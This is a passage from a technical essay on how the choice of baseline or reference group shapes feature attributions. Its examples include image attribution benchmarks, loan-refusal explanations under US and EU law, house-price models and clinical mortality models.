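The effect can be large even for standard methods on standard images. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested three methods with three baselines on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Two of the methods, Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients, are variants that replace the straight path with another one. The score is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test, so higher is better. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution and tracks how fast the model's confidence rises, and the deletion test removes them in the same order and tracks how fast it falls.

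| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the standard method's score. Each method did best with a different baseline, and the ranking of the methods also changed with the baseline. The spectral variant ranked first with the black and blurred baselines, while the guided variant did so with the mean colour.

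*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. It tests its own method with twelve baselines on two networks. The five constant baselines (black, white, a random colour, and the mean and median colours) were nearly interchangeable, and their scores for how well the attributions overlap with the object in the picture stayed within 8.4% of one another on both networks.

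Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between the formulas. Their method divides each change in the score according to the squared sensitivities and leaves out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, so a black pixel can get credit against a black baseline, and the baseline's colour matters much less. This result is reassuring about their method, but it doesn't transfer to standard Integrated Gradients, where Kim and colleagues found a large gap between two constant colours.

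Noise had no consistent effect in Myana's tests. Normally distributed noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, a recent transformer network, but barely changed it on ResNet101, an older convolutional network (0.162 to 0.158). Uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines on ResNet101, 0.166. A random colour worked as well as any other constant baseline on EVA-02 but made the attributions on ResNet101 about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the image. An engineer therefore can't use such results to choose a safe baseline unless they cover the engineer's own network.

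### When the right equations are known

The choice may seem arbitrary only because nobody knows how the world shown in an image produces the right answer. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided this problem by studying Lorenz-63, the classic example of chaos, which is defined by three known equations. Its state circles around one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. They trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly.

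Integrated Gradients gave roughly symmetrical results for the two lobes when the baseline was the system's mean state. When the baseline was an extreme state at the far left edge, attributions were close to zero for states near that edge and grew towards the right lobe, where the inputs differed most from the baseline. An all-zero baseline would have been stranger still, because in the raw coordinates it describes a state that the system never visits. SHAP, using real states close to the explained one for comparison, gave the largest attributions near the centre, where a small push can send the system to either lobe. That pattern resembles a map of sensitivities, as one would expect from comparisons with near neighbours.

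Higgs and colleagues knew the system's equations, so they could calculate the true sensitivities and check the network against them. But to build a physical counterpart of Integrated Gradients, they had to put those sensitivities into the same formula, which requires a baseline. Someone with complete knowledge of the system can check whether the network has learned the right response to a change, but must still choose which change to ask about.

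In climate research, different baselines answer different questions that scientists ask, so none has to be treated as the neutral one. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. The attributions relative to a map of zeros explained why the estimate was 15.4°C and not 0°C, and they highlighted the tropics and subtropics. Those relative to the average for 1850 to 1880 showed which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial climate, mainly land and the mid-latitude oceans. Those relative to 2025 explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and were small everywhere.

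### Why tests of faithfulness cannot settle it

Insertion and deletion, the most popular tests of an attribution's faithfulness, themselves depend on a baseline, because a deleted pixel, like a deleted word, has to be replaced with something. Faithfulness is how well attributions identify the pixels that matter to the model. Trying every baseline and keeping the one with the best score, as Kim's table seems to allow, therefore means choosing a baseline for the test first.

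With a linear model, attributions therefore score better on the test when they use the same filler as the test, just as marginal attributions scored better on the Lending Club test, which filled in averages. Suppose the weights are 5 and 1 and the input is (1, 10). With zeros as the filler, the second feature matters more, by 10 to 5. With (0, 9) as the filler, the first matters more, by 5 to 1.

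Picard and colleagues proved that, for any linear model, replacing deleted pixels with zeros makes Integrated Gradients (from a zero baseline) and several similar methods optimal on the deletion test. If the test instead adds random noise to the pixels, the effect depends on the weights and not on the pixels' values, so methods that report plain sensitivities become optimal. They then ran more than fifteen attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement used, so a researcher could promote a particular method by choosing a replacement that favors it.

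The insertion ranking was more stable across eleven fillers, but that is because the test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues wanted a filler that removes information without making the image unnatural. None of the existing fillers they tested did both, since those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data. Their generated image improved on this trade-off, but even a better filler makes the test depend on one particular reference.

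Comparing paths from the same baseline avoids this problem. Kavak and Wachinger separate the choice of baseline from the choice of path between it and the input. The baseline fixes the total to be explained, so changing the path can only redistribute credit among pixels, and it has no effect in a model without interactions. It therefore makes sense to ask which of two paths divides the total better. Two baselines generally leave different totals to explain, so comparing them means comparing answers to different questions.

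Separating the baseline from the path matters because many recent methods change both at once. They use a generative model, a network that produces images, to replace the black baseline with noise matched to the photograph and the straight path with a curved one. Kavak and Wachinger tested these changes separately in two such methods. With a diffusion model, straightening the path improved the result in 33 of 48 tests and worsened it in 3. With the other generator, straight paths did better in 10 tests and curved paths in 13, and the rest showed no clear difference. Shuffling the baselines, so that each photograph got noise matched to a different one, helped in 33 of 96 tests and hurt in only 7. Most of the reported advantage over standard Integrated Gradients evidently came from replacing the black baseline.

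Ordinary random noise did as well as the generated kind. These are averages over three image collections and two networks:

| Reference | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Images from the dataset (Expected Gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Matched noise with a curved path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One image of random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 |
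| Average over 16 images of random noise | 0.090 | 0.458 |

These results don't establish that random noise is a neutral baseline, because the tests fill deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. The noise is mid-grey on average, which is probably much closer to that filler than black is, so some of the gain is to be expected from the linear example. Another test uses no filler and checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. Averaged noise passed it 85% of the time and the black baseline 71%, so the improvement isn't only an effect of the filler. However, a classifier may rely on the background, and an attribution that points to the object would then pass this test despite being wrong.

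## Whom should a refused applicant be compared with?

If no reference is neutral, the outcome the person wanted is a sensible place to start. A refused loan applicant hoped to be accepted, so a lender can choose references from the people it accepted. It could use all of them, those who only just passed, or those most similar to the applicant.

### Starting from the question

Merrick and Taly want the person asking for an explanation to choose the references instead of accepting whatever the software supplies. Their framework has three steps, which they call formulate, approximate and explain.

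Formulating means writing a question that names the references. Suppose a grading program gives a student's work a B+. Merrick and Taly would compare it with the submissions that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. If most of the class did worse than B+, a comparison with everyone would mainly show the student what they did well.

To approximate is to draw references from the chosen group and compute Shapley values against each one separately. The spread of these single comparisons shows how far to trust their average. With $N$ references, an average attribution $\bar\phi$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval is

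$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the bicycle rental model, a sample of 100 references gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. A hundred references is a common choice, and KernelSHAP's official software warned users who supplied more. But a narrow interval only means that the sample represents the chosen group well, and the group may still be a poor choice.

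To explain is to summarise the comparisons, whether by their average, a few typical examples or the clusters described earlier.

### A refusal at Lending Club

They tried the framework on a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. They assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications, and chose a borrower with a high income whom it would refuse. The model put this borrower's risk of default at 0.28. Positive attributions are reasons for the higher risk:

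| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average risk in the group | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Anyone who saw only the first column would conclude that debts, credit score and income had nothing to do with the refusal. Changing the comparison group adds 0.09 to the total to be explained, and these three features account for 0.07 of that increase. Recently opened accounts remain the main reason, but their share of the total falls from about 70% to just under half. Sampling error can't explain the change, because the confidence intervals are all narrower than ±0.001.

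The two columns differ because the lender refuses 85% of applicants. An attribution against a group of references is the average of the attributions against each one, so the first column mostly compares this borrower with other refused applicants. On debts, credit score and income, the borrower was on balance much like them. Merrick and Taly regard those comparisons as irrelevant to explaining a refusal, which seems right. Even the borrower's high income counts slightly against them when the references are accepted applicants.

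### The outcome predicted and the outcome that happened

A lender can also group people by what they did instead of what the model predicted. Woźnica and colleagues compared one customer with people who had repaid and with people who had defaulted. The customer had defaulted, although the model's prediction was close to the median. Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with defaulters, whose outcome the model should have predicted for this customer, because the bank would want to know why the model had not predicted a higher risk. A customer who wanted a loan would have no interest in that comparison.

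It is better to compare a refused applicant with people the model accepts than with people who repaid. A lender only knows whether people repaid if it lent them money, and its current model might refuse some of those who did. Differences between the applicant and the borrowers it would refuse don't explain the applicant's refusal.

### Explaining the score or the decision

Even with accepted applicants as the comparison group, the Lending Club attributions add up to a difference in predicted risk, while the borrower asked about the decision to accept or refuse. A method could instead explain that decision, coded as 1 for accepted and 0 for refused. The two approaches can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

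Take a lender that adds points for income to points for savings and accepts anyone with at least 10. An applicant with 4 points for each has a total of 8, and the lender refuses. The lender has three accepted customers to serve as references:

| Accepted customer (income, savings) | Score: income | Score: savings | Decision: income | Decision: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 5) | −20 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
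| (5, 7) | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 8) | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −7 | −2.7 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

Income is the main reason for the low score, but savings are the main reason for the refusal. The first customer has far more income than the lender requires, and every surplus point counts in the explanation of the score. In the explanation of the decision, each accepted customer contributes a total of exactly −1, however far above the threshold they are.

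The choice of group also matters a little less when the lender explains the decision. If the group includes other refused applicants, the attributions from each comparison with one of them add up to zero, because both outcomes are 0. These comparisons can still shift attribution from one feature to another.

However, the decision is the same for a near miss and a hopeless application, so the total doesn't show applicants how far they fell short. Merrick and Taly explain the score instead, as does the method described next. A lender that explains the score should use references close to the threshold if it wants the explanation to be about the refusal. Otherwise, much of the total reflects how far the references scored above the threshold.

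### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that even a group of accepted applicants may be too remote from the person who was refused. A customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns little that is useful from a comparison with home-owners who have had accounts for decades. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, builds a new group for each applicant:

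1. It converts every feature to a percentile rank within the training data, which puts income, debts and the rest on one scale.
2. Among the training cases that the model accepts, it finds the 100 nearest to the applicant. The distance between two people is the sum of the differences in their ranks.
3. It computes SHAP values with marginal filling-in, using those 100 cases as the background data.
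4. For each feature, it adds an arrow pointing from the applicant's value towards the average of the 100.

The arrow shows the sign of $\mathbb{E}[x'_i] - x_i$, where $x'_i$ is the feature's value in an accepted neighbour and $x_i$ is the applicant's own. It is needed because attributions don't indicate which way a feature should change. Albini and colleagues give an example of two applicants with nearly the same attributions, one of whom must raise a feature to be accepted while the other must lower it.

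The 100 neighbours are real cases that serve as counterfactuals, but the second step could also use counterfactuals generated in other ways. In one variant, Albini and colleagues moved each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the decision boundary. This brought the group's average score close to the threshold, so the attributions added up to roughly the applicant's shortfall. The variant performed about as well as the original in their tests.

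Those tests measure a property called counterfactual-ability, meaning how little a person would have to change to reverse the decision by following the explanation. They simulate an applicant who sees only the $k$ features with the largest attributions against them and changes those features in the direction of the arrows, in random proportions, until the model accepts. The size of the change is the total shift in percentile ranks.

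Albini and colleagues ran this simulation on home equity loans, Lending Club loans and wine ratings, with up to 4,000 refused cases in each. Their hardest competitor was SHAP with a background drawn from all accepted cases. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a cheaper change, minus the percentage in which it led to a dearer one:

| Features the applicant may change | Home equity | Lending Club | Wine |
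|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

The nearby group wins in every row with two or more features. The paper also says the method finds the single most important feature to change, but the first row contradicts this for both kinds of loan, since an applicant who will act on only one reason would have done slightly better with the ordinary comparison. The leads are modest in most of the other rows too, and they reflect only the number of wins, not how much effort each win saved.

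The design also doesn't show whether Counterfactual SHAP's advantage came from better attributions or better arrows. Its arrows were fitted to each applicant, while its competitors had one set for everybody, based on each feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Separating the two effects would have required giving the competitors individual arrows too, which was possible because any comparison group has an average.

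The size of the group matters a great deal. When the applicant was compared with only the nearest accepted case, the home equity result for five features fell from +6.4 to −31.7. Groups of 10 to 100 generally did best. On the wine data, a group of 1,000 turned the lead for five features into a deficit of 37 points. The training data contained only 3,428 wines, so a group that large should give attributions fairly similar to those from a comparison with all the wines on the other side of the threshold. The arrows are therefore a likely cause of the deficit.

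### Would acting on the reason work?

A reason for a refusal can be correct and still make poor advice. Suppose a lender accepts only people with an income of at least 5 and debts of at most 2, and an applicant fails both conditions. When the applicant is compared with any accepted person, income and debts each receive half of the blame. But if the applicant pays off the debts and applies again, the lender will still refuse because the income is too low.

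The reverse also happens. In the lender's points system above, income was the main reason for the low score, but the applicant needed only two more points and could have got them from savings.

In the Lending Club case, refused applicants make up 85% of the pool and all have a predicted risk at or above the threshold. The average for all applicants is 0.14, so the threshold can't be much higher than 0.16. Removing the whole effect of the borrower's recently opened accounts would lower the predicted risk from 0.28 to about 0.17, which is probably still too high. (This calculation treats an attribution as the effect of changing one feature, which is only approximately true in a model with interactions.) The borrower also can't undo the opening of an account, and can only wait until it no longer counts as recent.

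Albini and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. For some simulated applicants, no change to the suggested features led to acceptance, which made the cost infinite. Albini and colleagues therefore reported wins and losses instead of average costs.

An arrow from a refused applicant to the average of the accepted neighbours can also miss the reason for the refusal. Suppose a model accepts people with very few accounts or very many, and refuses an applicant with five. If half of the accepted neighbours have one account and the other half have nine, their average is five and there is no arrow, even if the number of accounts is the only reason for the refusal. Moving towards a group's average helps only if the people near that average are also accepted.

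The simulation also assumes that features change independently and that moving ten percentile ranks takes the same effort for any of them. A real applicant may need years to move ten ranks in income and cannot choose their age. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how people act on explanations. Their results support using nearby accepted cases when several features can change, but the surest way to find out whether a change would reverse the refusal is to run the model with that change.

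### What American lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people the main reasons for refusing them credit. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official commentary on it. The section on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, directly addresses the comparison group.

It describes two acceptable methods for lenders that use a credit scoring system. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

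For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values against the same group, with the sign reversed. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The lender with eight past applicants would attribute the refusal to debts if it compared the applicant with all eight, but mainly to time in the job if it used only those who just passed. The regulation lets the lender choose between the methods.

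Neither official method uses all accepted applicants, the group that Merrick and Taly chose. The average accepted applicant may be far above the threshold, so comparing with this group can produce different reasons from both methods. A lender using this group would have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of one of the official methods. Counterfactual SHAP is closer to the first method, but it selects people who resemble the applicant, and some of them may have passed easily.

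The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has no such scores, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Shapley values can be used instead, but the commentary doesn't specify how to calculate them.

The rule limits the choice of filling-in method. The lender's reasons for refusal must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Marginal filling-in automatically satisfies the first condition, but a lender using conditional filling-in could violate it by naming a feature the model never used.

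The notice can be brief. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant then doesn't learn whether the value was too low or too high, or which group they were compared with. Someone who reads "income" on such a notice can't tell whether they earn less than most applicants or only less than those who passed.

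The bureau issued further guidance on automated refusals in a 2022 circular on lenders' duty to give specific reasons when complex algorithms make the decision, and in a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample forms. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, both ceased to apply on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice of withdrawal, the CFPB (2025) argued that much of its guidance had burdened companies without formal rulemaking, and adopted a general policy of avoiding new guidance.

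The circulars had only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give accurate and specific reasons. In 2026 that duty still rests on the act, the regulation and its commentary, which includes the two comparison methods. But lenders have lost the bureau's explanation of how these rules apply to complex models.

Some states are adding their own requirements. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI and show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Customers will also be able to correct mistakes. A list of the data can expose a wrong income figure, which an attribution might hide if the error brought the applicant close to the group's average. But the list doesn't show which of the correct figures affected the decision.

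### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. When such a decision is allowed, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, and lawyers have long argued about its legal force.

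The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of that argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, allowed the customer to demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not.

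That suggestion favours a counterfactual over an attribution. A counterfactual compares the customer with an altered version of the same customer, so it needs no group of other people. The judgment doesn't specify which data to change, by how much, or whether to consider only things a person can influence. It also doesn't rule out comparing the customer with others. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. This might affect methods like Counterfactual SHAP, whose references are real customers, although a lender could usually publish averages without identifying anyone.

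Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people an explicit right to an explanation. It covers decisions with serious effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention a comparison group, so it is unclear whether the main elements are those that separate an applicant from the average, from accepted customers or from the threshold. The American commentary is far more specific about the comparison group, although it is older and was written for simpler models.

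To find out what lawyers expect, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025) showed legal experts explanations of a fictional bank's decision to refuse a loan. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two explanations of the individual refusal, which came from SHAP, DiCE or LORE. DiCE lists altered applications that the model would accept, and LORE gives one rule for the refusal and another for acceptance.

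The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They preferred explanations of the individual case to the overall chart, and several wanted plain text alongside the plots. They were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would help a customer contest the refusal, but a small majority thought DiCE's altered applications would. The study varied the type of explanation but did not test different comparison groups for SHAP. It also had so few participants that a small majority may reflect a margin of only one or two people.

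Still, the experts' comments suggest that an applicant who wants a loan needs a different explanation from one who wants to challenge a refusal. The experts judged an explanation's legal value largely by whether it allowed people to exercise their rights, and they thought neither SHAP nor DiCE would help much to check whether a decision was lawful and fair. One participant wrote that the DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", because it would help the customer improve and apply again, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. A customer assessing that risk would need to know how the bank had treated other people in similar financial circumstances, which no altered version of the customer's own application can show.

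## Should the comparison be with similar cases?

An estate agent prices a home by looking at similar homes that sold recently, and a doctor judges an old man's fitness against that of other old men. Several explanation methods likewise use similar cases as references, whatever the predictions for those cases, whereas Counterfactual SHAP looks for neighbours only among accepted applicants. Like Reichenbach's narrowest class, a group of similar cases leaves out differences that nobody asked about, such as those between a studio flat and a mansion, but some of these may be important.

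### Weighting by distance

SHAP explains one prediction, but usually with references from the whole population. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues use a simple model to show what this misses. The model returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. If $x_2$ is 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ crosses zero, and $x_1$ has no other effect. SHAP gives $x_1$ the same attribution everywhere on one side of zero, however far the case is from the jump.

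With their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, the attribution of $x_1$ fades as the case moves away from the jump. The method keeps all the references but gives more weight to those close to the explained case:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, r_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S}, r_{i,\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is a reference case, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, which sets how fast the weights fall. With a bandwidth of 1, a reference at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has 0.02. A very large bandwidth gives the same result as KernelSHAP, while a very small one shrinks all attributions towards zero because the method compares the case with near copies of itself.

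This weighted average is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which statisticians have used since 1964 for kernel regression, where the outcome at a point is predicted by averaging the outcomes observed nearby. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prove that it also estimates the average over a neighbourhood from a sample of the whole population. Changing the bandwidth changes only the weights, so an analyst can plot the attributions over many bandwidths without running the model again.

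Because the distance counts only the left-out features, the comparison group changes with the set $S$, and a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution. Suppose a model returns a person's income and ignores how long they have lived at their address. The applicant's values for income and years at the address are (4, 4), and the references' are (5, 4) and (3, 9). For simplicity, references within a distance of 2 get full weight and others get none. When both features are missing, only the first reference is close enough, and the average prediction is 5. When the years at the address are known, only income counts towards the distance, so both references qualify and the average is 4. Each feature then gets −½, although the model uses only income. Calculating the weights once, from all the features, would avoid this, giving −1 to income and 0 to years at the address.

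In their experiments, narrowing the comparison group to similar cases reversed the direction of some features' effects. For a hot day in a model of daily bicycle rentals, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median day had 0.50, temperature raised the prediction relative to all days but lowered it relative to similar ones. The rental data show a similar pattern, with rentals rising with temperature over the whole year (a correlation of +0.47) but not among days within 0.05 of this one's temperature (−0.08). For a home in a poor part of Boston, the share of poorer residents lowered the predicted price relative to all homes but raised it relative to similar ones. The correlations among similar cases are weak, and they describe the data rather than the model. Still, extra warmth plausibly stops increasing rentals on a hot day, and a comparison with the whole year can't show that.

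Similar references also reduce the problem of impossible inputs, because a mixture of two similar cases is usually closer to a real case than a mixture of two dissimilar ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real rows from mixtures, and these did much worse when the references were close. The researchers then used the COMPAS data on defendants to build a deceptive model that relied only on race for rows that looked real and on an irrelevant column for rows that looked artificial. Averaged over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP gave race a larger share of the credit than KernelSHAP did.

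### What LIME means by local

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, is also meant to give local explanations. It creates altered versions of the case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving some versions more weight than others. The explanation consists of the formula's coefficients, which need not add up to a difference from any reference. But someone still has to choose where the altered versions come from, and that choice determines what "local" means.

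Two versions of LIME describe the model's behaviour over very different regions. The version for tabular data that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues discuss draws replacement values from the whole population. It weights each altered case by how many features keep their original values, not by how far the others have moved, so raising an income from 4 to 5 affects the weight as much as raising it from 4 to 80. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that draws altered cases from a narrow bell curve around the original.

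A line fitted only to nearby points can give a feature's coefficient the wrong sign. In the model with the jump, it gives $x_2$ a positive coefficient when $x_1$ is slightly below zero, even though a larger $x_2$ lowers the output there. This happens because the altered cases fall on both sides of the jump, and those on the far side have more influence on the coefficient.

### Comparable sales

When estate agents value a home, they take a comparable home that sold recently and adjust its price for the differences. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025), a paper from the American property company Zillow, turns this practice into a method called Pairwise Shapley Values. The method compares the case being explained with a single real case. It starts from the model's predicted price for the comparable home, whereas an agent starts from the sale price. If the model overvalues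 that home, the explanation starts from a price that is too high.

Xu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the reference. The "random" rule picks any case. The "similar" rule picks a case that is close on a general measure, such as Euclidean distance, and needs no knowledge of the subject. The "comparable" rule uses criteria from the field, which for homes include the date of sale, location, size and condition.

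Their main test used a model of house prices in King County, Washington, with a typical error of about 11%. For one home of 1,360 square feet, size lowered the predicted price by \$97,000 with marginal filling-in and by \$316,000 with conditional filling-in. Both methods drew on 100 homes from the training data, so most of the gap presumably comes from how they filled in values. Conditional filling-in also credits the home's size with the effect of features that usually go with it.

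The owner can learn what size of home the comparison used from the pairwise explanation, but not from either figure. Compared with a home that is 430 square feet larger, this one loses \$27,000 for its size and gains \$38,000 for lower traffic noise. An agent could check both claims, and might well question why two points of noise outweigh 430 square feet.

To compare methods, Xu and colleagues converted the attributions into dollars per square foot, using 500 random pairs of homes for the ordinary methods:

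| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 95 | 250 |
| Marginal | 172 | 239 |
| Conditional | 234 | 244 |
| Pairwise, random | 191 | 135 |
| Pairwise, similar | 189 | 139 |
| Pairwise, comparable | 189 | 139 |

The pairwise figures vary much less, but random pairs do as well as carefully chosen ones, so similarity can't be the reason. The conversion may be part of the reason. For the ordinary methods, it subtracts one home's attribution from another's, and two random homes differ in many ways besides size.

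Better evidence for using similar cases is that the more alike the two homes were, the more often a feature such as size changed the price in the expected direction. That makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If the model had wrongly learned that extra space lowers the price, a faithful explanation should show this.

Xu and colleagues also applied the method to polymers, predicting how well they store electrical energy, and to drugs, predicting whether compounds stop HIV from replicating. Yes-or-no features record which chemical substructures each molecule contains. If the reference molecule has the same backbone, the explanation assigns zero to the backbone and covers only the side groups, which suits a chemist deciding what to attach. The evidence for polymers and drugs consists only of example charts, though, since the numerical tests of the pairwise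 method all used homes.

### Patients of the same age

In medicine, the natural peers are often people of the same age and sex. Chen and colleagues trained their mortality network on the NHANES I survey. *Model independent feature attributions* describes the survey as covering 14,407 people aged 25 to 75, of whom 4,785 died before 1992. Given one person who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the person who died about 87% of the time.

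Chen and colleagues first chose the older men by hand as the comparison group for the 74-year-old man, then automated the choice with eight clusters. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, because an explanation that stresses a person's age gives them nothing to act on. They found that 1,000 references were enough for consistent attributions.

The group of older men covered ages 62 to 75, so age still contributed something for a man of 74. A man of 62 is among the youngest in this group, so his age should lower his predicted risk, but a man of 61 would be among the oldest in a younger group, so his age should raise his. Comparing each patient with people in an age range centred on his own age avoids this jump.

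In *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*, Meyer, Mejia and colleagues (2025) train a network on data from healthy people at a Bangkok hospital to estimate a person's age from six blood measurements and sex. An estimate above the person's real age suggests that they are ageing fast. To explain an estimate, the researchers compare the person with healthy people of about the same age, which they acknowledge is not standard practice.

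Comparing people with peers of the same age suits the paper's question unusually well. Age is what the network estimates, not one of its inputs, so matching on age removes no feature from the explanation. The network's raw estimates are also known to be too high for young people and too low for old ones. Peers of the same age share this error, so subtracting their average estimate removes most of it.

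Other recent clinical work uses broader groups. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* (2026) covers 472 patients aged 36 to 98 who received radiotherapy for bone metastases, and takes its references from the training patients. Age also tends to dominate clinical explanations. It had the strongest influence for most patients in *A Multicohort Machine Learning Framework to Predict Mortality in Elderly Patients* (2026), a study of heart disease. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026), the average size of the attribution to age was 0.75, compared with 0.20 for sex. Such results help researchers confirm that a model has learned something sensible, but a doctor treating a 75-year-old already knows that older patients are at higher risk.

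### What matching hides

When every reference matches the explained case on a feature, that feature gets zero and its effect moves into the group's average prediction:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[f] = \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[f]\big).$$

The attributions divide up only the first bracket. For the 74-year-old, the second bracket contains the extra risk that older men have as a group. Printing both averages beside the explanation would show how large that extra risk is, but not how much of it is due to age and sex themselves and how much to things that go with them, such as high blood pressure.

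Matching on a protected trait can do more damage than setting that trait to zero. Suppose the lender that refuses everyone from one district, where 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live, compares each refused applicant only with people of the same ethnicity. For a minority applicant, 80% of the comparison group was also refused, so the district gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For a majority applicant from the same district, it gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The rule that harms the minority most therefore looks like a minor factor in the minority's own explanations. If the comparison is with all applicants instead, the district gets 0.5 for both applicants.

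An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to compare people with similar finances but different ethnicities, which is nearly the opposite kind of match. The auditor must also decide whether to match on district. If both applicants come from the same district, they receive the same decision and there is no difference to explain. If they come from different districts, the explanation attributes the whole difference to district, and the auditor can ask whether that is a fair reason for a refusal. Pliatsika suggests that audits for systemic bias may need the whole population as the reference, while advice to an individual may need similar cases.

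### When neighbours are few

A smaller group also makes the explanation depend more on who happens to be in it. The refused applicant with an income of 4, three years in the job and debts of 3 has two equally close neighbours among the lender's past applicants, (3, 2, 4) and (3, 2, 2). Each differs by one unit on every feature. Debts raise the applicant's score by 4 points compared with the first and lower it by 4 compared with the second. If a method uses only one neighbour, how it breaks the tie determines whether the applicant is told that their debts are a problem.

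Weighting keeps more references but does not remove the difficulty. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth so that the closest quarter of the references has at most three-quarters of the weight. At that limit, 1,000 references have an effective sample size of at most about 430 by the usual formula, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. However, because neighbours resemble one another, their average is steadier than that of a random group of the same size. The approach works worst for people with unusual values, who have few neighbours at any bandwidth. Xu and colleagues accept that their method may find no suitable reference for such cases.

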